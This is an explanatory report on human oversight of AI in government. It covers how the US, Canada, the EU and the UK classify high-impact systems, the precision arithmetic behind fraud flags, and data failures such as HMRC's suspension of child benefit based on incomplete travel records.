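# Human oversight of AI in government: data quality, case review, monitoring and standards of reliability

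## What government AI does and where people check it

Government agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide who receives a benefit, which claims need a closer look, whose face matches a photograph and what matters in a long medical file. Some of these systems follow rules written by programmers. Others find patterns in past records, generate text or carry out a task in several steps. A mistake can deprive someone of income or liberty, so most rules for government AI require human oversight. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS) defines this oversight as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene.

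US civilian agencies reported about 3,600 uses of AI for 2025 to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, according to FedScoop's trade news report *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. By the count in Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026), the agencies labelled 445 of these uses high-impact, which means that the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety.

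That count leaves out much government AI. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) exempts the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, AI inside national security systems and most basic and applied research. Agencies may keep a use off the public list where the law protects the information, and they report twenty routine office tasks, such as sorting email or drafting documents, collectively. The inventories also omit AI efforts that ran through the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, according to *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) from the think tank Brookings. The total does include systems that affect nobody yet. Where agencies gave a stage of development, nearly 60 percent of uses were pilots or had not launched. The count also does not measure reach, since one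 entry may be a tool that ten employees use or one that scores every claim in a national programme.

### What goes in and what comes out

An eligibility check uses an applicant's income, household and other circumstances to find them eligible or ineligible. Florida's ACCESS, Texas's TIERS and California's CalWIN do this with rules that programmers wrote to match benefits policy. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) calls such systems hand-coded and notes that scholars disagree about whether they count as AI. These systems have typically failed because someone coded a rule wrongly or because a rule distorted the policy. A rule that works as written can also do harm. For example, one that refuses anyone with more than six months of continuous unemployment may shut out women on maternity leave.

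A risk score uses patterns in data to give a number instead of a yes or no. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, in Pennsylvania, uses a family's records to score the risk of child abuse or neglect from 1 to 20. Its developers fitted a logistic regression, a formula that gives each recorded factor a weight, to past child welfare records. Auditors can read the weights to see which factors raise a score.

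Most fraud flags come from a risk score and a cut-off. The model uses the details of a claim to estimate the probability that the claim is fraudulent or wrong, and any claim that scores above the cut-off goes to an investigator or is automatically put on hold. The agency's choice of cut-off matters as much as the model, because the same model can flag one claim in a hundred or one in ten depending on where the cut-off is set.

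Image and face recognition systems take a photograph or scan and return a label or a likely match. They generally rely on deep neural networks, whose learned logic even experts cannot meaningfully inspect, so auditors have to test them on images with known answers. The stakes vary widely with the use. OMB's list of routine office tasks includes unlocking a phone by face and cataloguing the items in a storage room, while police forces use similar software to identify suspects.

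Systems that produce text take documents or a question and return a summary, a draft or an answer. The Department of Veterans Affairs reports a high-impact use that summarises clinical data. Reported uses of generative AI at 11 federal agencies rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024, according to *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) by GAO, the audit office of Congress. An outside company has usually trained the underlying model for general purposes, and the model's published test scores may reveal little about how well it handles one agency's work. New York City's MyCity chatbot, meant to guide business owners through local rules, wrongly told them that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips. Rystrøm and colleagues attribute the failure to launching the chatbot without testing it enough on that specific task. Summaries also carry a less visible risk, because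 nobody can tell from a summary alone what it omits.

An agent receives a goal and takes a series of actions, such as searching a database and then using the result to fill in a form. Estonia is turning Bürokratt, a chatbot that began with hand-coded answers, into an early agent. A language model will query the state's data systems by itself to deal with complicated questions from citizens. An official can check a risk score before anyone acts on it, but an agent may have taken several steps before anyone checks them.

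### Where people can step in

Before launch, an agency can test the system on past cases with known correct answers, assess whom its errors would hurt, and ask people outside the project to examine it. OMB asks agencies whether they have taken each of these steps for every high-impact use in full operation. Tests run before launch cannot cover later changes in the incoming cases, or in how those cases relate to outcomes. Such changes, called drift, can make a model less reliable.

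Once the system is running, a person can check each case. When a person must approve or make each decision before it takes effect, the arrangement is usually called *human in the loop*. The official who checks an AI output in an individual case is a reviewer, and a reviewer's decision to depart from the system's recommendation is an override. The EDPS considers oversight during operation potentially the most consequential kind, because it gives someone the chance to stop an error before it affects the person concerned. Reviewers are less likely to stop errors when they have automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output, or the absence of an alert, despite other evidence that should make them doubt it.

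With a *human on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. The person has to notice when something goes wrong in a stream of activity, rather than approve a queue of decisions. Government Executive's list of high-impact uses at Veterans Affairs includes a tool for "AI Behavioral Anomaly Detection w/ Automated Enforcement", a description that implies action without prior approval. Rystrøm and colleagues argue that agents need this sort of oversight above all. Officials have to be able to constrain and interrupt an agent while it works, because an evaluation afterwards is too late to stop it from acting.

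Officials can also go back over finished work. For an audit sample, they draw cases at random, flagged or not, and check them thoroughly to estimate the true error rate. The draw must be random because officials who re-examine only the cases the system flagged learn nothing about the ones it missed.

The person affected has to start an appeal, which limits the errors that appeals can uncover. People contest a refusal or a penalty when they know about it and have the time and means. Hardly anyone appeals against a payment that was too high. An agency that judged its system by appeals alone would learn of some of its wrongful refusals and almost none of its overpayments.

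### One system with several checks

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) combines most of these checks in a single fraud model. People who claim Universal Credit, a state benefit, can ask for an advance before their first payment, and DWP paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a public record of the system, describes the process. The model, trained on the outcomes of earlier requests, uses live data from the claim to estimate the probability of fraud. High-risk requests go to an official, who reviews the available information and approves or declines them. The official does not see the risk score or know that the model referred the case. DWP also mixes in a control group of randomly selected requests, so a referral is only weak evidence against the claimant.

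DWP also uses the control group to measure the model's performance. It compares officials' decisions on those random requests with their decisions on the model's referrals, and for 2024–25 it found the model about three times more effective than random selection at identifying fraud risk. DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), compares the share of each claimant group that the model referred with the share of those referrals that officials confirmed as fraudulent. The model referred non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, although officials rejected the referred requests of both groups at an equivalent rate. It also referred some age groups more often than others, and those referrals were less likely to be correct. DWP kept the model in service and decided to retrain it. Claimants can appeal against a refusal through the ordinary route.

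DWP describes this as a process without automated decision-making, because a person decides every case that the model refers. The description fits refusals better than payments. When the department measures delay, it compares referred requests with requests that were approved automatically. A person therefore reviews a flagged request before it can be refused, while many unflagged requests are approved with no person involved. This division of work is defensible in a fraud control, but it means the department must rely on the random control group to find what the model fails to flag.

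### Counting the errors

Whether a model's flags deserve trust depends on its error rates and on the base rate, which is the share of all cases in which the problem is present. Suppose an agency receives 100,000 benefit claims and 2 percent of them are wrong, so the base rate is 2 percent. A model flags 80 percent of the wrong claims and 5 percent of the correct ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
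|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Wrong claims | 1,600 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Correct claims | 4,900 | 93,100 | 98,000 |
| All claims | 6,500 | 93,500 | 100,000 |

The 4,900 correct claims that the model flagged are false positives, and the 400 wrong claims that it missed are false negatives. Precision is the share of flagged claims that are wrong. Here it is 1,600 out of 6,500, or about 25 percent, so about three in four people whom the model flagged had submitted a correct claim.

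Nothing has malfunctioned. Correct claims outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1, so a small error rate among the correct claims produces more flags than a high success rate among the wrong ones. If *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of wrong claims that the model flags and *f* the share of correct claims that it flags, then

precision = (*b* × *s*) / (*b* × *s* + (1 − *b*) × *f*).

The same model's precision would rise to 64 percent if the base rate were 10 percent, and fall to about 3 percent if it were 0.2 percent. An agency therefore cannot assume that the precision it measured in one programme will hold in another.

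Overall accuracy does not show any of this. The model in the example classifies 94,700 of the 100,000 claims correctly, so a vendor could truthfully advertise it as almost 95 percent accurate. A model that never flagged a claim would be 98 percent accurate but find no wrong claims. A model with low precision can still be useful. Officials who checked 6,500 claims at random would expect to find 130 wrong ones, while the 6,500 that this model flags include 1,600.

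The example also shows why one kind of check cannot replace another. Reviewers who examine every flagged claim can clear the 4,900 people the model wrongly flagged, but they will never see the 400 wrong claims it missed. Someone has to sample the unflagged claims to find those, and a random sample of 1,000 would contain about four.

Similar arithmetic applies to DWP's statement that its advances model is three times more effective than random selection. If 2 percent of randomly selected requests were fraudulent, a threefold improvement would give a precision of only 6 percent. DWP reported in a letter to members of Parliament that officials had rejected around 7,000 requests the model rated high-risk over three years. Calculating the model's precision would also require the number of requests it referred.

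For another British system, the proportion is public. Two-thirds of the housing benefit claims that a DWP algorithm marked as high risk over three years were legitimate, according to The Guardian's *DWP algorithm wrongly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024), which puts precision at about one-third. In the pilot, two-thirds of the high-risk cases that officials reviewed had involved a wrong payment, according to *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024) by Big Brother Watch, the campaign group that obtained the figures. Either a lower base rate in the wider caseload or a model that had become worse at telling claims apart could explain the fall by itself, and the published percentages are consistent with both.

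The harm from false positives depends on what happens after a flag. For Universal Credit advances, an official decides each flagged request, and legitimate requests decided this way took a median of one day longer than those approved automatically. In housing benefit, a flag led to an investigation, and more than 200,000 people were investigated without cause. If the agency in the example stopped payment on every flag and waited for complaints, 4,900 claimants would lose money they were entitled to, and the agency would learn of its mistakes only from those who managed to appeal.

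## Sorting systems by the harm they could do

Testing, trained reviewers and appeal routes cost money and take time, so governments reserve the strictest oversight for the systems that could do the most harm. They use different tests to identify those systems. The US government considers how much a decision depends on the AI's output. Canada scores the likely effects of the decision, and the European Union (EU) lists purposes for which AI counts as high-risk. The choice of test matters because an agency that keeps a system out of the strict category usually avoids all the duties attached to it.

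### The American test

The main US rules are in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, which OMB issued on April 3, 2025 and which is usually cited by its number, M-25-21. It binds federal agencies but not the states, which run many benefit programmes. It does not cover AI inside national security systems, and it exempts intelligence agencies from its strictest duties. It also excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so a hand-coded eligibility checker falls outside it even if a coding mistake could do serious harm.

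OMB defines a use of AI as high-impact if its output "serves as a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests. Those interests include civil rights and privacy, access to jobs, housing, credit and government services, health and safety, and critical infrastructure. OMB does not define "principal basis", but because it wrote "a" rather than "the", an official's judgment and an AI output could both be principal bases of the same decision.

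OMB also lists 15 categories of use that it presumes to be high-impact. They include patient diagnosis, face matching and crime forecasting by police, risk assessments of foreign nationals who want to enter the country, and the hiring and firing of federal staff. One category covers benefits, from application through fraud detection to penalties. The presumption applies only to AI that serves as a principal basis for a decision, so an agency can argue that a listed use is not high-impact because the output plays a lesser role. An official who concludes that a listed use is not high-impact must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, who can overrule the conclusion.

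An agency must follow seven minimum practices for each high-impact use. Before launch, the agency must test the system under conditions that reflect its expected use. If the vendor withholds the model, the agency can test it by sending queries and studying the answers. The agency must also complete an impact assessment, which covers the system's purpose, the quality of its data, its possible effects on privacy and civil rights, and its costs. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and a named official signs to accept the risk.

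The other five practices mostly concern the system in use. The agency must monitor it for poor performance and harm, train the people who operate it, and provide human oversight. It must also give people affected by a decision access to a timely human review and a chance to appeal, and give users and the public a way to provide feedback. OMB softens several of these duties with "where feasible" or "when appropriate". It requires human oversight to be suitable for a high-impact use but does not always require a human in the loop. In OMB's example, an automatic safety mechanism has to act at once, so the agency must find another form of oversight.

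A chief AI officer can waive any of the seven practices for a particular system. The officer must find in writing that applying the practice would, on balance, make people less safe or their rights less secure, or that it would be an "unacceptable impediment" to the agency's most important work. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, criticised the same wording in earlier federal rules because it was probably too easy for agencies to satisfy. The officer cannot delegate the power to grant waivers, must report each one to OMB within 30 days and must certify every year that it is still valid. The agency must also publish a summary of each waiver and the reasons for it, as far as law and policy allow.

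Pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them. The agency must still apply the practices where practicable and let people opt out where possible. OMB sets no maximum number of people or months, so a pilot could affect many people before anyone had to decide that it was no longer a pilot.

Agencies had 365 days, until April 3, 2026, to document that their high-impact uses met the minimum practices. An agency must safely discontinue any high-impact use that does not comply.

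### Does a reviewer make a tool low-impact?

OMB wrote that a use can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight". A footnote to the same passage adds that AI can form part of a decision process in a listed category without being high-impact, because its output may not be a principal basis for the decision. Agencies have relied on the footnote to exempt tools whose output a person reviews, and their critics rely on the main text. The two statements are consistent if the classification depends on what the reviewer does, not merely on whether there is one. Any looser reading would defeat the memorandum's purpose, because human oversight is one of the seven practices and an agency could avoid the other six by claiming to have met that one.

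The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has exempted its autonomous surveillance towers, which watch stretches of the border and alert agents when their software detects what is probably a person. *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (Froude, 2026) quotes the department's explanation that the software "merely alerts to the presence of an item" that its developers trained it to recognise. Froude, an analyst at the legal advocacy group Democracy Forward, replies that people cannot unsee an output, so whatever they do next depends partly on it. Froude also argues that because agents cannot watch the whole border themselves, the alerts determine what they look at and where armed officers go.

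The argument about unseeing is too broad, since a map or a colleague's remark also influences an official, and OMB's threshold is higher than mere influence. The argument about selection is harder to answer. An agent can check an alert against the camera image, but that only confirms that someone is there. The alert is still the reason officers are sent to that spot, and nobody reviews the places where the software raised no alert. DHS could respond that an alert affects nobody's rights until an officer acts on what they see. The classification then depends on whether the relevant decision is the dispatch or the arrest, and OMB does not explain how to choose when one decision leads to another.

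The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, has made a more careful case for exempting reviewed tools. Its memo *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026), sent to all agencies on August 27, concerns one of the categories presumed to be high-impact. OPM accepts that human oversight does not by itself exempt a tool. But it argues that if an official examines the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and then adopts the result, the official's "independent review, evaluation, and adoption supply the decision's own justification", so the decision would stand without the AI, even though the AI may have helped.

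Suppose a tool screens résumés by finding and summarising each applicant's evidence for the minimum qualifications, with references to the documents. The official considers the whole application, decides, and gives reasons that refer to the documents and not merely to the summary. OPM would generally not consider this use high-impact, but it would if officials in practice approved the output without checking the record, or if their written reasons only restated the AI's. A tool that scores candidates would also be high-impact if the certifying official could not trace a score back to the agency's scoring plan and the applicant's answers. To guard against automation bias, OPM also does not allow the absence of an alert to replace the official's own certification when AI checks a file before a job offer.

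OPM's position fits the text of M-25-21, but it is hard to reconcile with the tool's purpose. *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, an OPM blog post that accompanied the memo, presents AI as a way to shorten a hiring process that takes 87 days on average. An official saves little time by reading every document, but is no longer reviewing independently if they trust the summary instead. OPM tries to address this problem by having agencies check samples of the output for accuracy. These checks are valuable, but they give officials a reason to rely on the output, and the more officials rely on it, the more it becomes a basis for their decisions.

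Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, welcomed the OPM memo's clear instructions in FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). But Anex-Ries objected that a tool can greatly affect an outcome without being subject to the minimum practices, and said summaries and recommendations about a candidate will "pretty logically" have a big bearing on who is hired. Anex-Ries added that a high-impact label only requires safeguards and does not forbid a tool, as OPM's memo also states.

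The exemption also makes it harder to check whether it was justified. It depends on a claim about how reviewers behave, but M-25-21 does not require an agency to monitor a tool it has classified as not high-impact. OPM offers agencies model wording that commits them to reconsider if tests or audits show that the review is not working as described, but this commitment has no effect unless someone carries them out. An agency could produce better evidence by recording how often reviewers override the tool and by having some reviewers decide cases without seeing its output.

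The Biden administration's rules covered AI that controlled or significantly influenced an outcome, according to Brookings. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on those rules, told FedScoop that it is much easier to determine whether AI is part of the decision-making process than whether it is a principal basis. Friedler's test would cover more tools and remove the incentive to overstate a reviewer's role. A separate requirement that the decision have a significant effect would still exclude trivial tools.

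Officials inside agencies also disagree about what counts as high-impact. The Small Business Administration (SBA) has been piloting a model, bought from the software company Palantir, to find fraud in pandemic assistance loans. Its managers said the use was not high-impact, even though it might flag loans as fraudulent. The agency's inspector general disagreed, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026), and the pilot was missing from the agency's public inventory. SBA accepted a recommendation to develop a better process for identifying high-impact uses.

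### What the compliance figures show

Agencies reported 445 high-impact uses for 2025, or 12.3 percent of the inventory, according to Brookings. In 2024, they had placed 351 uses, or 16.5 percent, in the corresponding Biden-era categories. The share fell even though the number rose, partly because the inventory grew so quickly. NASA's reported uses alone rose from 18 to 425, which FedScoop attributed to fuller reporting of research projects.

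Matching individual entries gives better evidence of the new definition's effect. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the two years. Of those in the stricter Biden-era categories, 175, or about 85 percent, kept a high-impact label, and 32 lost it. The downgraded uses included nine law enforcement tools at the Justice Department. For more than half of all downgrades, the agency said the output was not the principal basis for a decision. Eight other uses gained the high-impact label. The new definition therefore left most of the high-impact uses in the category, but it gave agencies a way to remove some serious tools. FedScoop also counted 110 uses that agencies presumed to be high-impact and then decided were not.

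Brookings also found that more than 85 percent of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the information that OMB requires about testing, impact assessments, monitoring or appeals. These gaps are a failure of transparency, but an agency may have safeguards that it did not report. The Department of Veterans Affairs, for example, published less about its risk management in 2025 than in 2024, and Friedler told FedScoop that the department might still be taking the same care. Even a completed entry is only the agency's own account and does not show how well the safeguard works.

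Agencies began publishing their 2025 inventories in January 2026, before the April 3 deadline for the minimum practices, so gaps in those lists do not prove that agencies failed to comply by the deadline. FedScoop reported that several agencies changed their inventories around the deadline, some by adding detail and some by removing the high-impact label. An agency might remove the label to correct a mistake or to avoid a duty, and the inventory alone rarely shows which.

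DHS did not post its revised inventory until July. FedScoop reported that it listed more than 50 high-impact uses, and Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology called the revisions "puzzling and uneven". In October, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026), in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, concluded that DHS and its immigration enforcement agency, ICE, had not met even the administration's minimal transparency standards. The problem predates M-25-21. *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory*, by the think tank New America, found that in 90 percent of cases the department's 2024 inventory did not answer three important questions about harmful effects, disparities between groups and appeals.

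Some AI tools are missing from the public inventory. Records that advocacy groups obtained through a lawsuit show that ICE ran about 42 AI tools in May 2024, when the inventory listed 23, according to the legal and security publication Lawfare. The law allows agencies to withhold some uses, so the difference does not prove a violation, but compliance rates calculated from the inventory may not hold for the unlisted tools.

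### Canada starts from the effects

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, reverses the order of the American test. It applies to federal systems that make administrative decisions about people or assist the officials who make them, including software that follows hand-written rules. Before launch, the department completes an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that assigns points for features such as the vulnerability of the people affected, the kind of data used and how long the effects would last. The total, as a percentage of the maximum, determines which of four levels the system is assigned.

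| Level | Score | Expected effects | Human role |
|---|---:|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none, brief and reversible | The system may decide alone |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | The system may decide alone |
| III | 51–75% | High, continuing and hard to reverse | A person must make the final decision |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high and irreversible | A person must make the final decision |

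The level also determines other duties, including how much outside review the system needs and how fully the department must explain a decision. A department cannot avoid assessment by saying that a person reviews the system's output. The questionnaire asks whether the system only assists an official, but this is one answer among dozens. A weakness of Canada's directive is that each department scores its own system, so a department whose score is just above a boundary has a reason to revise its answers.

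### Europe lists purposes

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classifies a system mainly by its intended purpose. Annex III lists high-risk purposes, including evaluating job candidates. The list also covers AI that authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for public benefits or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. The reason, according to Recital 58, is that people who apply for or receive such benefits typically depend on them and are in a vulnerable position in relation to the authorities.

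A provider can still show that a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, which includes not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. This exemption covers systems that perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already finished, look for departures from earlier patterns of decisions, or carry out a preparatory task. It is narrower than the American one, because an output can materially influence a decision without being a principal basis for it. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people by automatically evaluating personal characteristics such as behaviour, reliability or economic situation.

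Hiring shows how much the two approaches differ. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes software that reads applications, scores candidates and draws up a shortlist, after which human resources staff make the final decision. The system is high-risk under the AI Act even though staff make that decision. Under OPM's reading of the American rules, similar software could avoid the high-impact label if officials reviewed the underlying applications and could trace each score.

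Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, at least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although legislation can lift this requirement in policing, migration and border control. Article 14 is more specific than OMB's "suitable" oversight, but it mostly covers what overseers must be able to do, and overseers who can override a system may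 still rarely do so.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due in August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law of July 2026, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from December 2, 2027 for the purposes listed in Annex III, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system already in use before the relevant date is generally exempt until its design changes significantly, but public authorities' existing high-risk systems must comply by August 2, 2030 even if their design does not change. The amending law also shortens the public registration of systems for which a provider claims an exemption. The provider must still document its reasons before launch and show them to national authorities on request.

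### When a decision counts as automated

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions include decisions authorised by legislation that also protects the person's interests. The word "solely" seems to leave the same loophole as "principal basis", since an organisation could add a reviewer who approves everything.

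The EU Court of Justice narrowed that loophole in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her credit score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but would not reveal the weights it used. It argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, there would be a gap in protection, because the lender would not know how SCHUFA had produced the score and SCHUFA would have no duty to explain.

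Under the ruling, whether a decision-maker relies heavily on a score depends on what happens after the score arrives. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to refusal of a consumer loan. To show that its reviewers were independent, an agency would therefore need evidence of how often they departed from the score, not just a written procedure. The Court did not set a percentage at which reliance becomes heavy, and the case concerned a score that one company passed to another. The same reasoning could apply to a score that an agency produces for its own staff, but the ruling does not settle this.

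Under the United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone who applies this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. If a significant decision is solely automated, people have the right to receive information, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement.

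DWP's advances model should pass this test, at least for refusals, because the reviewing official sees neither the score nor the referral and so cannot defer to them. But the model still selects most of the people whose requests get a closer look.

### One system under three sets of rules

Suppose an agency uses a model trained on past cases to rank 100,000 benefit claims by their probability of being wrong. Investigators review the 6,500 highest-ranked claims. They request documents, interview claimants and decide whether to change the payments, which continue during the review.

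Fraud detection in government services is on OMB's list, so a US federal agency would have to presume that this use is high-impact if the ranking is a principal basis for a decision. The ranking is almost the entire basis for opening an investigation, while the evidence the investigator gathers is the basis for cutting a payment. An agency that considered only the payment could therefore declare the use not high-impact. OPM's argument would not fully support that conclusion, because an investigator's independent review can justify the result for one claimant but cannot explain why the agency investigated that claimant and not another. The better reading is that the use is high-impact when an investigation itself imposes a real burden, such as an interview or a suspended payment. The case for exemption is stronger if investigators only check records the agency already holds. In both cases,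 the agency makes the first decision about its own tool.

In Canada, the ranking would need an impact assessment because it assists officials who decide about benefits. Suppose the answers gave a score of 52 percent, which is Level III. A department can reduce its score by 15 percent if its safeguards earn at least 80 percent of the available points. That would lower the score to 0.85 × 52, or about 44 percent, which is Level II, and the directive would no longer require a person to make the final decision. Good safeguards should earn some credit, but here the credit would remove the requirement for one of the most important safeguards. The investigators in the example would still decide each case, but only because the agency chose to work that way.

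Ranking benefit claims for investigation probably counts as evaluating eligibility, which would put the system in the high-risk category of the EU's AI Act. The agency could argue that the investigator does the evaluating. The European Commission, the EU's executive, excludes systems that only recommend which body or person should assess an application, but this system also estimates which claimants are receiving money they are not entitled to. If it is in the category, the agency could not use the exemption for preparatory tasks, because the system profiles people.

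If the agency launched the system before December 2, 2027, it would have until August 2, 2030 to meet the high-risk duties. The GDPR would apply throughout. If investigators began suspending nearly every highly ranked claim without examining it, a claimant could use the SCHUFA ruling to argue that the ranking had become the decision.

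## How bad data becomes bad decisions

Placing a system in the strictest category does not improve its data. The common phrase "garbage in, garbage out" covers several faults that enter at different points and need different fixes.

Training data is the past cases developers use to build a model, and live data is the information about the person whose case the system is handling now. A fault in the training data changes the model's results for everyone, or for everyone in some group, while a fault in the live data can produce a wrong result for one person even if the model is perfect. Hand-coded eligibility software has no training data, but it can still refuse an eligible applicant if a clerk types in the wrong income.

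Developers also need a recorded answer for each past case, such as "fraudulent" or "correct". This answer, called the label, may be wrong. It may also be a proxy, a recorded quantity used in place of the one that matters, such as arrests in place of crimes. Labels are selective when an agency knows the outcomes only of cases that someone examined because of earlier decisions.

| Fault | What goes in | What comes out | Can a reviewer see it in the case file? |
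|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or stale record | An old address or a cancelled trip | A wrong result for that person | Only if something else in the file contradicts it |
| Record joined to the wrong person | A stranger's wages or travel | A result that belongs to someone else | Sometimes, if names, dates or places clash |
| Missing group | Few past cases of a certain kind | Unreliable results for that group | No, the file looks complete |
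| Wrong label | Past cases with the wrong answer | Repeated mistakes, or a misleading test score | No, the error lies in other people's files |
| Proxy | Arrests in place of crimes | A good prediction of the wrong thing | Rarely, because each record may be accurate |
| Selective labels | Outcomes only for examined cases | Estimates that may not hold for other cases | No, the missing cases have no outcome to read |

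### The missing return journeys

In 2025 the UK tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), suspended child benefit for more than 23,000 claimants because travel records suggested they had left the country. About 6.9 million families receive the benefit, and they must generally live in the UK. Some claimants emigrate without reporting it, and HMRC may have no contact with a family between a child's birth and 16th birthday. To find these claimants, HMRC sent claimants' details to the Home Office, the interior ministry, according to *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog. The Home Office compared the details with airline passenger data and returned the names of those who seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks.

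The rule was reasonable, but the records were too incomplete and inaccurate to apply it. Airlines supply passenger details before departure, so the data included people who had booked a flight and stayed at home. It covered only flights, so a family that flew out and came back by ferry or through the Channel Tunnel had no recorded return. People who flew from Northern Ireland could also return unrecorded, through Ireland and across the land border. Some people were linked to someone else's travel records, and some enquiries concerned children born after the supposed absence. The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands* describes a family that booked a trip to Portugal for October 2023, could not go because of a serious illness, and received HMRC's letter two years later.

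HMRC knew about many of these gaps, and the Home Office had advised it that travel data alone could not prove where someone lived. In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff first searched payroll tax records for signs that the claimant still worked in the UK, which removed about one in eight matches. For the full rollout, HMRC had to rely on temporary staff, so it moved the payroll check, which it judged too difficult for them, to the end of the process. The Home Office also searched five years of travel instead of one, a change that HMRC noticed only afterwards. Between August and October 2025, HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries and suspended payment at the start of each.

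By July 27, 2026, HMRC had closed about 23,700 of these cases, confirming about 14,400 claimants as eligible and finding about 9,300 ineligible, according to its September 2026 letter to the House of Commons Treasury Committee. The travel match therefore had a precision of about 39 percent. HMRC estimates that the exercise protected £60 million, but most of the people whose payments it suspended were entitled to them. In Northern Ireland, 744 of the 826 claimants were eligible, a precision of about 10 percent.

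The published account gives no sign that HMRC used AI. The National Audit Office describes a comparison of two sets of records with a fixed 12-week threshold, and HMRC told the auditors that it did not use automated decision-making to open enquiries, suspend payments or end claims. A sophisticated model would have failed in the same way if HMRC had given it the same flight data with the same return journeys missing. Staff acted on each case, but this did not prevent the errors, because the evidence most likely to contradict the travel record was in a payroll system that nobody checked until later. Staff also could not easily examine the travel record itself. The Treasury minister Tomlinson (2025), in *Child Benefit*, told Parliament that HMRC did not directly access the Home Office's passenger name records.

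Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation, argued in evidence to Parliament that the pilot had been a missed warning because 46 percent of its results were wrong. That figure includes people whom the payroll check cleared before they lost any money. Among the 3,656 claimants whose payments HMRC suspended in the pilot, 61 percent were ineligible, compared with 50 percent in its other child benefit checks. This gave HMRC some reason to think the method worked, but the pilot had tested travel data together with a payroll check, so its results could not justify using the travel data without that check.

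A national programme should take particular care not to join records to the wrong person, because even a tiny error rate affects many people. If a matching process attached a stranger's journey to one child benefit claimant in 1,000, about 6,900 families would have a false travel history. A reviewer might notice a wrong date of birth, but could easily miss a mix-up between relatives who share a surname and address.

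### Groups that the data leaves out

A model trained on few cases of a certain kind has little basis for predicting new ones. The agency may not notice, because a small group hardly affects an overall score. If a model is right for 60 percent of a group that makes up 2 percent of the caseload, and for 96 percent of everyone else, its overall accuracy is still about 95 percent. Likewise, excluding Northern Ireland from the child benefit exercise, where nine in ten enquiries concerned eligible people, would have raised overall precision only from 39 to about 40 percent.

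An agency can find such a problem only if it records who belongs to the group. In the United States, dozens of federal datasets have disappeared under President Trump and the government has removed or altered hundreds of categories of data, according to FedScoop's *Meet the former U.S. data chief taking the ‘Lorax’ approach* (2026). Denice Ross, the former U.S. chief data scientist who now leads a project tracking these changes, used to help agencies break down their data to find communities that programmes had overlooked. An agency that no longer holds a category of data cannot compare its model's error rates across the groups in that category.

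### When the recorded answer is wrong

Labels often record how a case ended, which may differ from the truth. Many child benefit claimants never answered HMRC, and its chief executive said it had deemed them to have left the country, according to PublicTechnology's *HMRC restores 17,000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle* (2026). As HMRC settled the remaining cases, the share of closed cases it classed as ineligible rose from 8 percent in December 2025 to 41 percent in February 2026. Failure to reply is some evidence of emigration, but a family that has moved across town may also not receive the letter. The number classed as ineligible later fell by about 300, as claimants asked HMRC to reconsider and sent more evidence.

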